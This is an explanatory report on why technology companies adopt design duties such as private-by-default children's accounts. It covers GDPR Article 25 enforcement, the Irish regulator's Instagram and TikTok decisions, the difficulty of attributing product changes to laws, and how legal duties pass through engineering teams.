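# What has made technology companies accept design duties toward their users

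## What a design duty is, and how to tell whether it changed a product

A design duty is an obligation on how a company builds a product, rather than on what people say or do with it. Examples include a rule that children's accounts must be private by default and a rule against interface tricks that steer children into sharing more data. Legislators wrote such duties first into privacy law and then into laws on children's online safety, and they now propose similar ones for AI chatbots. It is much less clear whether these duties have changed products, and whether the law or some other pressure caused the changes that did occur.

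Two European design duties are often cited. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to build data protection into their systems and default settings. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* recounts that software engineers had worked out this idea well before legislators took it up. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. A court order, a purchasing contract or an app store's terms can also impose a design duty, and a company can take one on by agreement.

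A design duty is easy to confuse with three other kinds of obligation. A content duty obliges a company to remove or restrict certain material, a disclosure duty to tell users something, and a consent duty to ask them before doing something. A company can meet all three without changing how its product works, by deleting posts, publishing a notice and adding a box to tick. The distinction also decides cases in American courts. New Mexico's suit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleged that the company's own design choices and deceptive statements, rather than user content, had exposed children to harm, according to New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The state had good reason to frame the suit that way, because a federal provision, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users publish.

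Five outside pressures, or drivers, may lead a company to accept a design duty. Regulation relies on a statute or code and an agency that can issue fines. A company changes its product to avoid a fine, or to shape what counts as compliance before the agency decides. In litigation, a plaintiff claims that a product's design caused harm, and the company faces damages, a court order or a settlement. A court may enter the settlement as an enforceable order, called a consent judgment. In procurement, a large customer such as a government or school district writes design requirements into its contracts, and a vendor that wants the sale builds to them. Apple and Google control how most apps reach phones, so a developer that ignores their app-store rules can lose its distribution. Reputational pressure comes from the press, parents, advertisers and a company's own staff. They can't compel a change,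 but a company may fear losing users, revenue or recruits.

### Five depths of change

"The company changed its product" can mean almost anything, so it helps to rank changes by how much they alter the product. Autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, illustrates the full range of these changes.

The shallowest change is a new document, such as a risk assessment, a policy or a page of advice, while the next video still starts as before. Even the document can be inadequate. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026), in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, concluded that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of autoplay and similar features under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It also found that tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page did too little to reduce those risks.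 Both findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

The next type of protection is the user tool, which works only if a user or parent finds it and switches it on. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), drawing on press accounts, reports that a draft of the EU's Digital Fairness Act would oblige companies to let adults turn autoplay off. Few people use such tools. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, told the US Senate that 400,000 children used its parental controls, out of 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%. NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds* also cites research by a centre the school shares with Northeastern University, which found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools were either broken or too hard for young people to find.

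Unlike a user tool, a protective default applies unless someone switches it off. In 2021 YouTube announced that it would turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17, who could turn it back on. A protective default may use the same switch as a user tool and differ only in its starting position, but that position determines what happens to everyone who never opens the settings.

Removing a feature leaves users no setting to turn it back on. New Mexico asked for a partial removal, a ban on autoplay for minors during school and sleep hours, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the court declined in August 2026. The court held that features used across the industry, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, needed action by the legislature or the executive, and that an order against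 Meta alone could put the company at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors.

The deepest change is to the objective, the quantity that a ranking system is trained to increase. For example, a company could keep autoplay but have its recommender system select videos that viewers are likely to report later were worth watching, instead of those with the longest predicted viewing time. The Commission has moved in this direction by calling on Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", where engagement means measured use such as time spent or clicks. This is also the kind of design duty that American courts most readily treat as a duty about content. The New Mexico judge would not order such a change. PPC Land reported that he found the state's proposals on algorithm design "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought that an order on ranking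 would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment because ranking alters how content appears.

A deeper change does not always benefit users more. A default that spares millions of teenagers an hour of late-night video may do more good than a slight adjustment to a ranking formula. Some changes also fall between steps, such as a prompt that makes the user choose. It is stronger than a buried switch because users don't have to look for it, but weaker than a default because it doesn't protect users who tap "on".

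### Why the cause is hard to find

YouTube changed autoplay in the summer of 2021. Within about two months, Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s, TikTok added pop-ups asking the same age group who could watch their videos, and Facebook limited how advertisers could target minors. Enforcement of the Children's Code was due to begin that September, but the companies were under other pressures too. Axios' *Spooked by new laws, tech doubles down on kids' privacy* (2021) reported that members of Congress were pressing them to extend their British protections to American teenagers, and that TikTok and YouTube had both paid large fines to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. Fortune (2021) also cited press reports about sexual predators. According to Fatherly, the American group ParentsTogether had been campaigning for YouTube to change autoplay. The campaigners at the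 5Rights Foundation credited the Children's Code in *Raft of tech changes to protect children*, but YouTube's own announcement didn't mention any law.

The causes of the settlement that Meta reached with 52 attorneys general in August 2026 are just as hard to separate. James Speta, a law professor quoted in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026), attributed it to mounting lawsuits, recent defeats in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and growing anger among parents. An advocate quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) pointed to the evidence emerging at trial and to a bill pending in California. These accounts are compatible, so we can't tell from them which pressure Meta could have withstood if it had been the only one.

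Companies also change their products before a duty takes full effect. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) provides the fullest record, listing 128 child privacy and safety changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. Of the 25 protective defaults from 2021, 21 came in the summer or early autumn, around the September date when the Children's Code took full effect. A year before that date, a TikTok executive had told a UK parliamentary committee that the code was "already changing our business operations". Simply comparing the months before enforcement with the months after would therefore count much of the code's effect as part of the baseline. A late order, by contrast, could be credited with changes that earlier pressures produced. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that some of the restrictions the New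 Mexico court imposed on Meta match changes the company had already made.

Companies' accounts of their motives aren't neutral either. Only five of the 128 announcements mentioned a law. Four cited the DSA and one cited an EU directive on audiovisual media. None cited the Children's Code, although Wood gives it most of the credit for 2021. He argues that companies see little to gain from praising a law if doing so might encourage another. The incentive changes in front of legislators, because a company that already complies looks responsible and can argue that further rules are unnecessary. Google told the UK Parliament that it had added protections to comply with the code, and TikTok told the US Senate that it had "voluntarily implemented much of" the code in America. NetChoice, a trade association to which all four companies belong, sued to block California's version of it.

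People who pass or promote laws also like to claim results. Wood's study came from a research centre that the London School of Economics runs jointly with 5Rights. That connection is a reason to separate his counts from his interpretation of what caused the changes, but not to discard the counts, which rest on announcements anyone can look up.

### Five tests of attribution

No single observation can settle attribution, meaning which driver caused a given change. Five tests help, and because they fail in different circumstances, a claim that passes several is much stronger than one that passes only one.

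The first test is whether the change came as the pressure rose. Companies anticipate rules, so the timing has to be measured from when a rule's content becomes predictable, not from when enforcement begins. The Children's Code does well on this test. The four companies announced 42 changes in 2021, more than in any other year of the period, and only 12 of their 63 protective defaults came before that year. But timing can separate two drivers only if they peak at different times, and several peaked together in 2021. Small numbers can also mislead. Snap's changes peaked in 2023, which Wood thinks may show a stronger reaction to newer EU and UK laws, but Snap announced only 11 changes in the whole period.

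The geographic test is whether the change shipped only where the law applies. Pinterest, for example, stopped showing targeted advertising to users aged 13 to 17 in the UK and the EU. European law explains that boundary, whereas a worldwide worry about reputation would not. A change confined to the regulated territory is strong evidence that the law caused it, but a worldwide change is only weak evidence that the law didn't, because maintaining one version of a product may be cheaper than maintaining two. Amazon told American lawmakers in 2021 that it would consider which of its UK measures it could extend globally. Conversely, *Meta should provide same online protections for children in UK, minister says* (Howse, 2026) reports that a British minister asked Meta for the protections it had promised in its American settlement.

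A comparison with firms that the duty does not cover shows what would have happened without it. If those firms change just as much, the cause is probably something else. Some standalone AI chatbots, for example, may fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act, yet their makers have introduced safety measures. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) reports Wood's later conclusion that the cause is unclear, but that it could be American lawsuits or state legislation. It is hard to find firms that a duty does not affect at all. Meta's 2026 settlement puts pressure on TikTok, YouTube and Snap even though it does not cover them, because about $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on whether those three become bound to equivalent obligations, and Meta has publicly urged two of them to join.

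Testimony and internal documents can reveal motive directly. A launch memo that cites a statute is better evidence than a press release, because its author was trying to get a feature approved, not to impress outsiders. But such documents rarely become available outside the company unless a court or regulator obtains them. Wood wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed, and eight answered, none fully. His second study covered 70 platforms, and five replied, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026).

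Persistence is the slowest test because it requires the pressure to lift, as when a court strikes down the law, a consent judgment expires, or newspapers lose interest. If the protection then disappears, the company was probably keeping it because of the pressure. If it survives, we can conclude less, because the company may have come to like the change, found it too cheap to bother reversing, or expected the pressure to return.

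Protections can also weaken while the law remains in force. YouTube said in 2021 that autoplay would be off by default for teenagers. But its undated help page on age-estimation software says that users estimated to be under 18 "will be prompted to toggle Autoplay on or off". If that wording is exact and describes the current product, YouTube has replaced the default with a prompt. The page doesn't mention a change or give a reason for one. Such a change would fit a wider pattern among the same four companies. Posos Devrani notes that protective defaults made up about half of all their changes up to early 2024, while user tools, led by parental controls, were the largest category from 2024 to 2026. She allows that there may be a more innocent explanation, which is that the companies had already built most of their defaults.

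### A worked example

A calculation called difference in differences combines several of these tests. It subtracts the change where the law does not apply from the change where it does. Suppose a company's products have 10 protective features in each of two regions, and one region passes a design law. Two years later, the products have 16 such features in that region and 14 in the other. The regulated region gained 6 and the other gained 4, so the difference in differences is 2. It would be hasty to conclude that the law produced two features.

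The subtraction is sound only if the law had no effect outside its own territory. Now suppose the company wrote most of its compliance code once and shipped it everywhere. The same totals could have arisen like this:

| | Regulated region | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Features before the law | 10 | 10 |
| Added for other reasons | 1 | 1 |
| Added because of the law | 5 | 3 |
| Features after the law | 16 | 14 |

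The law produced five features at home, and three of them also shipped abroad. Subtracting the growth abroad removed those three as if they had been part of the background trend. In general, let *b* be the growth that would have happened anyway, *e* the law's effect in its own region and *s* the part of that effect that spills over to the other region. The regulated region gains *b* + *e* and the other gains *b* + *s*, so the difference is *e* − *s*, which equals the law's effect only when *s* is zero. If the company ships everything worldwide, *s* equals *e* and the difference is zero, even if the law caused every change.

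If the background trend was the same in both regions and no protections would have disappeared without the law, the totals still put *b* between 0 and 4 and the law's effect at home between 2 and 6. To narrow the range, the analyst needs a company with no business in the regulated region. If such a company went from 10 features to 11 over the same two years, *b* is about 1 and the law's effect is about 5. If that company copied its larger rival, the estimate of 5 is too low.

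A newspaper campaign confined to the regulated region would also distort the comparison, but by inflating the difference, as would moving safety engineers there from projects elsewhere. The calculation also treats every feature alike, so a company that added six parental controls nobody opens would score the same as one that turned autoplay off for every child.

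## Data protection by design: the legal duty and its enforcement

Article 25 of the GDPR imposes one of the broadest design duties in force. It applies to organisations as different as Facebook and a block of flats with a security camera. It took effect in May 2018, so we can judge from several years of enforcement whether it changes products.

### From privacy engineering to statute

According to Dewitte, architects used the phrase "privacy by design" in the 1960s when they wrote about privacy in the home. The computing idea dates from the early 1980s, when the cryptographer David Chaum worked out how people could send messages and make payments without anyone tracing them. Until then, computer security had meant protecting a system's owner from intruders and misbehaving users. Chaum's work inspired a field called multilateral security, which treated the owner's design choices as a possible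 source of risk to users.

In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority and a research laboratory wrote a report for Ontario's privacy commissioner on separating a person's identity from their use of a system. Some writers trace the term "privacy-enhancing technologies" to that report, although the techniques were more than a decade older. In the 1990s Ann Cavoukian, who served as Ontario's commissioner, proposed privacy by design, a wider principle that covered business practices as well as software.

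The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive mentioned the design stage, but mainly in connection with security. The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2008, in *I v Finland*. A woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her hospital records, and the hospital had kept no log that could show whether they had. Finnish law allowed her to claim compensation, but the court held that this was not enough because the state owed her "practical and effective protection" against the intrusion happening at all. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, argues that the judgment in effect made design part of the human right to privacy, at least for health data.

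During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament wanted a tougher article than the one that passed. Its version also bound processors, the firms that handle data on another organisation's behalf. It left out cost as a consideration and made data protection by design a condition of bidding for public contracts. The Commission and the Council of member states supported none of these proposals. In the final text, the duty falls on controllers alone and cost is a consideration. Public buyers "should" take the principle into consideration, but this appears only in the preamble.

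### What the article requires

A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Article 25(1) requires the controller to adopt "technical and organisational measures" that put data protection principles into practice. One principle is data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose requires. The measures can be technical, such as replacing names with codes, or organisational, such as training staff. The duty applies when the controller decides how to process data and throughout the processing.

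In choosing measures, the controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. A measure that a small shop could reasonably skip may therefore be compulsory for a social network. Cost has proved a weak excuse. When Bologna's airport argued that encrypting the data in its whistleblowing app would be too expensive, the Italian regulator rejected the argument and fined the airport €40,000.

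The second paragraph requires that, by default, the controller process only the personal data it needs for each purpose. That limit covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. In particular, personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". The paragraph lists no qualifying factors, and Bygrave notes that it applies "apparently without qualification" and is more concerned with results than with process. A social media account that the whole world can see from the moment a child signs up is almost exactly what the paragraph describes.

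Neither paragraph binds a company merely because it makes software. The preamble says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. The drafters expected controllers to pass the pressure on to their suppliers, and regulators have judged controllers on the products they chose. The Belgian finance ministry put free tax documents behind a Microsoft login and argued that Microsoft had made the login compulsory. The Belgian regulator held the ministry responsible because it had chosen Microsoft's service. The Italian regulator fined a university €200,000 over exam-monitoring software that an outside supplier had made. A Danish university passed a similar review after searching the market for the least intrusive product, one that recorded students only during the exam and kept the recordings for 21 days.

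That pressure depends on buyers having a choice and using it. The gap matters less for the large social networks, because Meta and TikTok design the services they run and are therefore the controllers for their own products.

### Bygrave's doubts and the enforcement record

Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, published his critique nine months before the GDPR took effect. He admired the article's ambition but expected it to have little influence on how engineers build systems. He thought regulators would struggle to impose stiff penalties under its first paragraph because the wording was so general and the guidance on methods so thin. He wrote that the legal language worked as "a form of encryption" to engineers without legal training. He also considered the incentives to comply few and indirect. In his view, the duty did not cover many of those who make basic design decisions,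 such as internet standards bodies, and it conflicted with the business methods of powerful companies and governments.

In *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) reviewed five years of decisions for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. They found more than 150 decisions by European regulators that mentioned Article 25. From these and from court rulings, they selected the 82 decisions and 10 rulings they thought most important, all released before March 2023. Because they chose cases for their importance, we can't use the sample to estimate how often companies break the rule or what a typical penalty is, but it does show what regulators have been able to punish.

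Regulators have been able to punish a great deal under Article 25, contrary to Bygrave's expectation. The clearest case is Facebook's contact search, which let people find a friend's profile by typing in a phone number or email address. Scrapers ran huge batches of numbers through it, and a dataset covering 533 million users ended up online. Users' numbers were searchable by default, including numbers they had entered only to secure their logins. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €265 million, €150 million for breaching the first paragraph of Article 25 and €115 million for breaching the second. The DPC also named designs that would have helped, such as returning several near matches instead of one exact match.

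But the fines are spread unevenly. The review's country totals add up to about €772 million for decisions that mention Article 25, and €670 million of that comes from two Irish cases described below, the Facebook scraping case and the Instagram case. Twelve Finnish decisions produced €733,000 in total. In Romania, an apartment owners' association was fined €500 for displaying a person's image on its camera notice. These totals also include penalties for other breaches. Only €75 million of Instagram's €405 million fine was for Article 25.

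According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, regulators often found a breach of Article 25(1) without citing any of the GDPR's general principles, and in many other cases they tied the breach to several principles at once. The Facebook scraping fine rested entirely on Article 25. But when a hacker stole patients' records from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, the regulator found that the company had also breached the security rules. When a regulator finds several breaches, it is harder to tell whether a company that later changes its product is responding to Article 25 or to another rule.

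Many of the failures had little to do with product design as a user would understand it. A Polish court lost an unencrypted USB stick with data on 400 people on probation. A Hungarian employer had no rules on who could open a sick colleague's email. Other cases concerned design choices that affected users directly. Clicking the "X" on Discord's main window left people connected to the voice chat, where others could still hear them. The French regulator held that this default breached Article 25 and fined Discord €800,000. The Finnish regulator objected that a hospital district's staff phones and tablets tracked location by default. Without telling callers, a Hungarian bank used software to assess how upset they sounded and decide whom to call back first. The Hungarian regulator fined it about €700,000.

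Bygrave's complaint about vagueness still holds in one respect, because companies often can't find out in advance what would satisfy the rule. In early 2021, for example, the Italian regulator held that TikTok's age checks, which relied on asking users for their age and watching their behaviour, fell short of Article 25, but it did not say what would be good enough. The Irish regulator examined TikTok's age verification in the second half of 2020 and proposed to find that it complied with the same article. Italy objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which settles disputes between national regulators, did not require a change on that point. Regulators also disagree about whether they can act before anything has gone wrong. The Belgian and Italian authorities have applied the article before any processing had taken place, but the Austrian authority refused to act on a complaint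 about a poorly protected public repository because the complainant couldn't show that anyone had improperly seen his data.

German courts have been just as divided over whether users can sue. In January 2023 a court in Heilbronn rejected a scraping victim's claim, holding that Article 25 gives individuals no right of their own. The same month a court in Stuttgart awarded another victim €300 over Facebook's default search setting. That setting had exposed hundreds of millions of people, so consistent awards of even this size would have created a much stronger incentive than most regulators' fines.

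Fines are poor evidence on Bygrave's point about engineers, and interviews can test it better. One set of British audits suggests that some organisations had not put the duty into daily practice. Of 11 academy trusts, which run groups of state schools in England, 72% had not documented or explained how they minimised and pseudonymised data, and 54% had not built privacy into their project and risk management. School trusts have fewer engineers and lawyers than Meta, so the result may not apply to large technology companies.

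### Public by default: Instagram and TikTok

The DPC's decisions on Instagram and TikTok offer the best chance to trace how the legal duty in Article 25 leads to product changes. Both concerned children's accounts that were public by default, and in both cases dated records show what the regulator and the company did.

The Instagram case began with the contact details shown on business accounts. Any user aged 13 or over could switch to a business account, which offered statistics on followers and posts, but until September 2019 anyone who switched had to publish an email address or phone number. According to the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022), David Stier, a data scientist, warned Facebook in February 2019 that these details were visible in the code of profile pages, including those of apparent minors. Facebook denied that this was a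 security flaw but agreed to remove the details from the code. Stier then went to regulators.

On 16 July 2019 the DPC emailed the company with questions. Three days later the company defended the contact requirement, saying that users were "clearly advised" of it. On 4 September it dropped the requirement. It later told the DPC that the change was to suit creators and small businesses without a separate work phone or email. That explanation has some support, since the company had launched a "creator" account without the requirement on 8 July, before the DPC's email. Still, it dropped the requirement less than seven weeks after defending it to the regulator. The company also reversed its fix to the page code in August 2020 by putting email addresses back in. It removed them again around November, after further contact with Stier and about two months after the DPC had opened a formal inquiry.

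By then DPC staff had also created accounts for fictitious 15- and 16-year-olds and noticed that every new account was public. The DPC saw no need for this, since children could find and follow people without making their own posts public. It also thought Instagram's safety measures mostly dealt with harm after it arose instead of preventing it.

Instagram changed its sign-up process twice during the inquiry. On 16 March 2021 it began asking new users under 18 to choose between a public and a private account. On 27 July it made accounts private by default for new users under 16, or under 18 in some countries. Those who already had public accounts only got a notification about the benefits of switching. Instagram's *Giving young people a safer, more private experience* (2021) attributed the new default to company research that found young people liked more privacy, and reported that eight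 out of ten accepted the private setting in tests. Because people tend to keep default settings, that figure can't show how many would have chosen privacy unprompted.

TikTok's change came earlier and went further. Fox (2021), in *Strengthening privacy and safety for youth on TikTok*, announced on 13 January 2021 that all accounts belonging to under-16s would be private by default, existing accounts included. The DPC opened its formal inquiry eight months later and confined it to the last five months of 2020, before the change. The main dates for the two companies are as follows:

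| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Private default for under-16s | 27 July 2021 (new accounts) | 13 January 2021 (all accounts) |
| Formal inquiry opened | 21 September 2020 | 14 September 2021 |
| Draft decision went to other EU regulators | 3 December 2021 | 13 September 2022 |
| Final decision | 2 September 2022 | 1 September 2023 |
| Total fine | €405 million | €345 million |

Both companies had adopted the private default for under-16s more than a year before they were fined, so neither fine can have directly caused it. The cause may have been the inquiry, the expectation of one, or something else.

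The inquiry is a plausible cause of Instagram's change. The DPC sent the company a preliminary draft of its decision on 11 June 2021, and Instagram announced the private default 46 days later, while its lawyers were still preparing their reply. The company also had a financial reason to act before the final decision, because the GDPR requires regulators setting a fine to consider what a company has done to reduce the harm. After it was fined, Meta described the settings as old and said it had updated them over a year earlier. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out that the update came after the DPC had begun investigating and alerted the company. But other pressures that summer, including the Children's Code, could also explain the timing.

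The formal inquiry can't explain TikTok's change because it began eight months later, a gap that Fox (2023) emphasised in *Response to the Data Protection Commission's Decision*. But the regulator may have influenced TikTok before the inquiry. Matheson's *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data* dates its first engagement with TikTok on the subject to January 2021, the same month as the change, without specifying which came first. NDTV also reported that US federal regulators had ordered TikTok a month before the change to disclose how its practices affected children and teenagers. The dates are therefore consistent with an early response to the GDPR, to US pressure or to the approaching Children's Code.

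TikTok faced no formal Irish inquiry, yet it made accounts private by default six months before Instagram did, and it switched existing accounts as well as new ones. So a formal inquiry was not necessary for a company to adopt a private default in 2021. Instagram may still have acted sooner because of the inquiry it faced, TikTok's example, or both.

The final decisions are more likely to have caused the changes that followed them. TikTok's 2021 private-by-default setting left out 16- and 17-year-olds, although the DPC counts everyone under 18 as a child. On 15 September 2023, the day the regulator announced its decision, TikTok said that new users of that age would soon find "private" already selected when they signed up. The decision ordered TikTok to bring its processing into compliance within three months. TikTok had probably been working on the redesign for some time, since the draft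 decision was a year old. Even so, it had left the gap open for more than two and a half years and closed it just as the order took effect, which is the strongest sign in either case that enforcement of Article 25 changed a product.

Instagram later moved existing teenagers into restricted, private accounts too, but the Irish decision explains this step less well. ABC News' *Instagram makes teen accounts private as pressure mounts on the app* reported that the company started in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia, and left the EU until later. If the Irish order had been the main reason, the EU would probably have come first.

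The fines also had less to do with the design duty than the headlines suggested. The largest part of TikTok's €345 million fine, €180 million, was for failing to tell children clearly who could see their posts, according to IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*. TikTok appealed in October 2023, and the DPC's register still listed the appeal as pending in September 2026, according to *TikTok fined €345M over children's default settings*. An Irish fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, which means TikTok announced its new setting for older teenagers at least three years before it had to pay anything. This suggests that the order and the prospect of further penalties mattered more than the fine itself.

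## How engineering teams turn a legal duty into a product

Before a regulator's order changes any software, lawyers have to decide what the law requires, and privacy staff have to turn their answer into requirements that engineers can build. Product managers then weigh that work against features meant to attract users. Engineers build the change, and reviewers approve it for release.

A legal duty can weaken as it passes from lawyers to the privacy team, product managers, engineers and reviewers. Suppose a law allows a children's app to collect only the location data it needs. The company's lawyers might decide that a notice about the collection is enough. If they read the law more strictly, the privacy team might ask that the app store only the child's city, and a product manager might postpone that work until a friend-finding feature has shipped. An engineer told vaguely to "protect location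 data" might encrypt the exact coordinates but leave the app collecting them, and a reviewer looking for security flaws would find none.

Researchers have found losses like these at real companies, mostly by interviewing the people who do the work.

### From statute to requirement

*Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) gives one of the fullest accounts. Waldman, a law professor, interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, and the article draws on those who had worked at high-tech companies, from start-ups to Google and Facebook. He also interviewed 14 private-firm lawyers whose work included privacy.

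Almost every lawyer understood privacy as giving users notice and a choice about what happens to their data. One partner said she wrote privacy policies for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because nobody else read them. Understanding privacy this way turns a design duty into a disclosure duty. The lawyers may have been reading the law correctly, since American privacy law relied heavily on notice. Lawyers advising on Article 25 of the GDPR might have answered differently.

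The lawyers also had little direct involvement in design. Few outside lawyers spoke to a client's engineers, and most relied on in-house counsel or the chief technology officer to tell them how the company used data. Several in-house lawyers said they waited for designers to come to them. But an engineer who doesn't recognise a privacy problem won't raise it, so the lawyer can't apply the law to it.

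Once lawyers have settled on what a law means, someone has to write it down in a form engineers can use. For *Privacy by Design*, Kosenkov, Zabardast and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people at eight companies about how they turned the GDPR into specifications, the documents that set out what to build and how. Only one of the twelve, a head of IT compliance and audit, used a tool made for GDPR compliance. The others adapted general methods: interviewing legal experts, using checklists from customers and vendors, following good cybersecurity practice or working from the terms of a contract.

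Checking whether a product meets a legal duty is hard because few people understand both the law and the technology. One interviewee told Kosenkov and colleagues that people with legal knowledge often don't know the technology, while those who know the technology struggle to read the text of the law. Another said that developers forget why an earlier project handled data as it did and have to work it out again. That interviewee's team had built a system without thinking about the GDPR, and discovered further requirements only when it documented where the personal data went.

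Researchers who have tried to translate legal duties into specifications disagree on the form the translation should take. When Kosenkov and colleagues compared earlier attempts, they found that some treated users' consent as a condition the system must satisfy, some as a component to build, and one as both. The choice can affect the product, because a team whose specification lists only a "consent manager" can build one and overlook what makes consent valid.

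The twelve practitioners also disagreed about whether to integrate compliance with the company's other concerns. Seven wanted to integrate it, and five wanted to keep it separate to make it easier to manage. Separation helps an auditor find the relevant parts of a system, but it may also encourage everyone else to treat privacy as another team's job.

The GDPR seems to have changed engineers' work most in these early stages. In *The impact of general data protection regulation on software engineering practices*, Leite, dos Santos and Almeida (2021) studied four small Portuguese software companies and found the largest changes in identifying requirements and modelling the system, with no noticeable change in coding. This is plausible, because once a team has specified that a record must be deleted after 30 days, programming the deletion is ordinary work. The finding also suggests that programmers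 won't necessarily notice a requirement that the team missed. The study covered only waterfall development, in which a team finishes each stage before starting the next, so the finding may not apply to companies that revise their products every week.

### Priorities, code and sign-off

A written requirement still has to compete for engineers' time. The former general counsel of a New York technology company told Waldman that privacy issues joined the engineering queue, where speed and functionality came first. A former start-up programmer had "a thousand things to do" and said privacy "wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done". The general counsel said nobody pushed harder because the risk of FTC enforcement was fairly low. On this account, weak enforcement lowers a privacy task's place in the queue long before any investigation.

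A survey also suggests that many engineers lack the time or backing for this work. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) reports a survey of 124 engineers, nearly a quarter of them doctoral students. Only 62% worked for organisations that expected them to consider privacy mechanisms, and only 22% thought that time was not a problem. The respondents came from a computing conference's mailing list, and many worked in research, so product teams at large platforms may differ.

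Lack of authority was a more common obstacle than lack of knowledge. About half of the engineers (52%) said they didn't have the autonomy to build privacy controls into their systems, whereas 26% said they didn't know enough to do it. Most accepted some responsibility, but 37% did not.

Bednar and colleagues explored that reluctance in interviews with four senior engineers and two heads of academic software groups. Two of the six said they felt responsible for privacy, but both also said in the same interview that they weren't. One reasoned that if he didn't develop the system, somebody else would. Of the 243 comments about privacy, 77% were negative, sceptical or pessimistic. Five of the six saw privacy as a legal matter that legislators had to settle before engineers could act, although Europe had had a data protection directive since 1995. The interviews took place before the GDPR took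 effect, so they can't show whether it changed these attitudes.

Engineers' reluctance may matter less than it appears. Bednar and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Szekely of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands, most of whom would carry out a privacy decision even if they disagreed with it. This obedience lets a company neglect privacy with little resistance from its staff, but it would also let a company under legal pressure build protections that its engineers dislike.

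Engineers who are willing to carry out a legal duty can still build the wrong thing. Nine of the technologists Waldman interviewed explicitly equated privacy with encryption, and others described it in similar terms. Encryption can keep intruders out, but it doesn't limit what the company collects or make a teenager's profile private. Eleven interviewees recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case through a five-minute video. Fifteen found it difficult in practice to consider what users needed. Some of them designed for themselves instead, but what an engineer understands is a poor guide to what a 13-year-old will understand.

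Conversations among developers give a more favourable impression. Greene and Shilton, as summarised by Bednar and colleagues, studied iPhone and Android developer forums and found that concern for users was common. They also found that outside prompts, such as a platform's approval process or a user's request, could start wider discussions about privacy. Forum posts have the advantage that developers don't write them for a researcher, but they don't show what developers ship.

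The final review should catch what earlier steps missed. Google set up a privacy team in 2010 and often pointed to its size as evidence of commitment. Several former employees told Waldman that the team was supposed to work within design groups but often acted as a separate department that cleared products at the end. One remembered that the reviewers wanted to know only whether anyone could hack the product. A manager then announced that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees thought the team didn't really want to get in the way. Objections are harder to act on at that stage because engineers may have to rebuild a finished feature.

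### The dispute over symbolic compliance

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley academics, reached a much more hopeful conclusion after talking mainly to the people in charge of privacy. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) first set out their argument, using interviews with American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) extended the research to Germany, France and Spain, bringing the total to more than 60 interviews. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the UK. They told Solove, a law professor who runs a privacy training company, that by then they had conducted over 100 interviews, including some with engineers at the same firms.

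Privacy officers at leading American and German companies had real influence over product design. In the United States, these officers often belonged to senior management, and they placed trained staff in business units to raise problems while a product was still taking shape. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and directed 300 more who handled it within their own units. Some companies also set privacy "checkpoints" that a project had to pass. Privacy officers in France and Spain had less influence over design and worked mainly on formal compliance.

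Germany, France and Spain worked under the same EU directive, so its text alone can't explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of it to how much interpretation national laws and regulators left to companies. In the United States, the FTC enforced a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which did not specify what a company had to build. Executives therefore needed someone who could judge what regulators, campaigners and customers would accept next, which gave the privacy officer authority. German regulators mostly advised companies, and German law required firms above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer. The French regulator, however, issued detailed registration requirements, and the Spanish one publicly punished companies that neglected formalities. Companies in both countries left interpretation to the regulator and concentrated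 on the formalities.

Spain's example shows that tough enforcement doesn't necessarily improve design, because companies that are punished for missing paperwork have good reason to produce paperwork.

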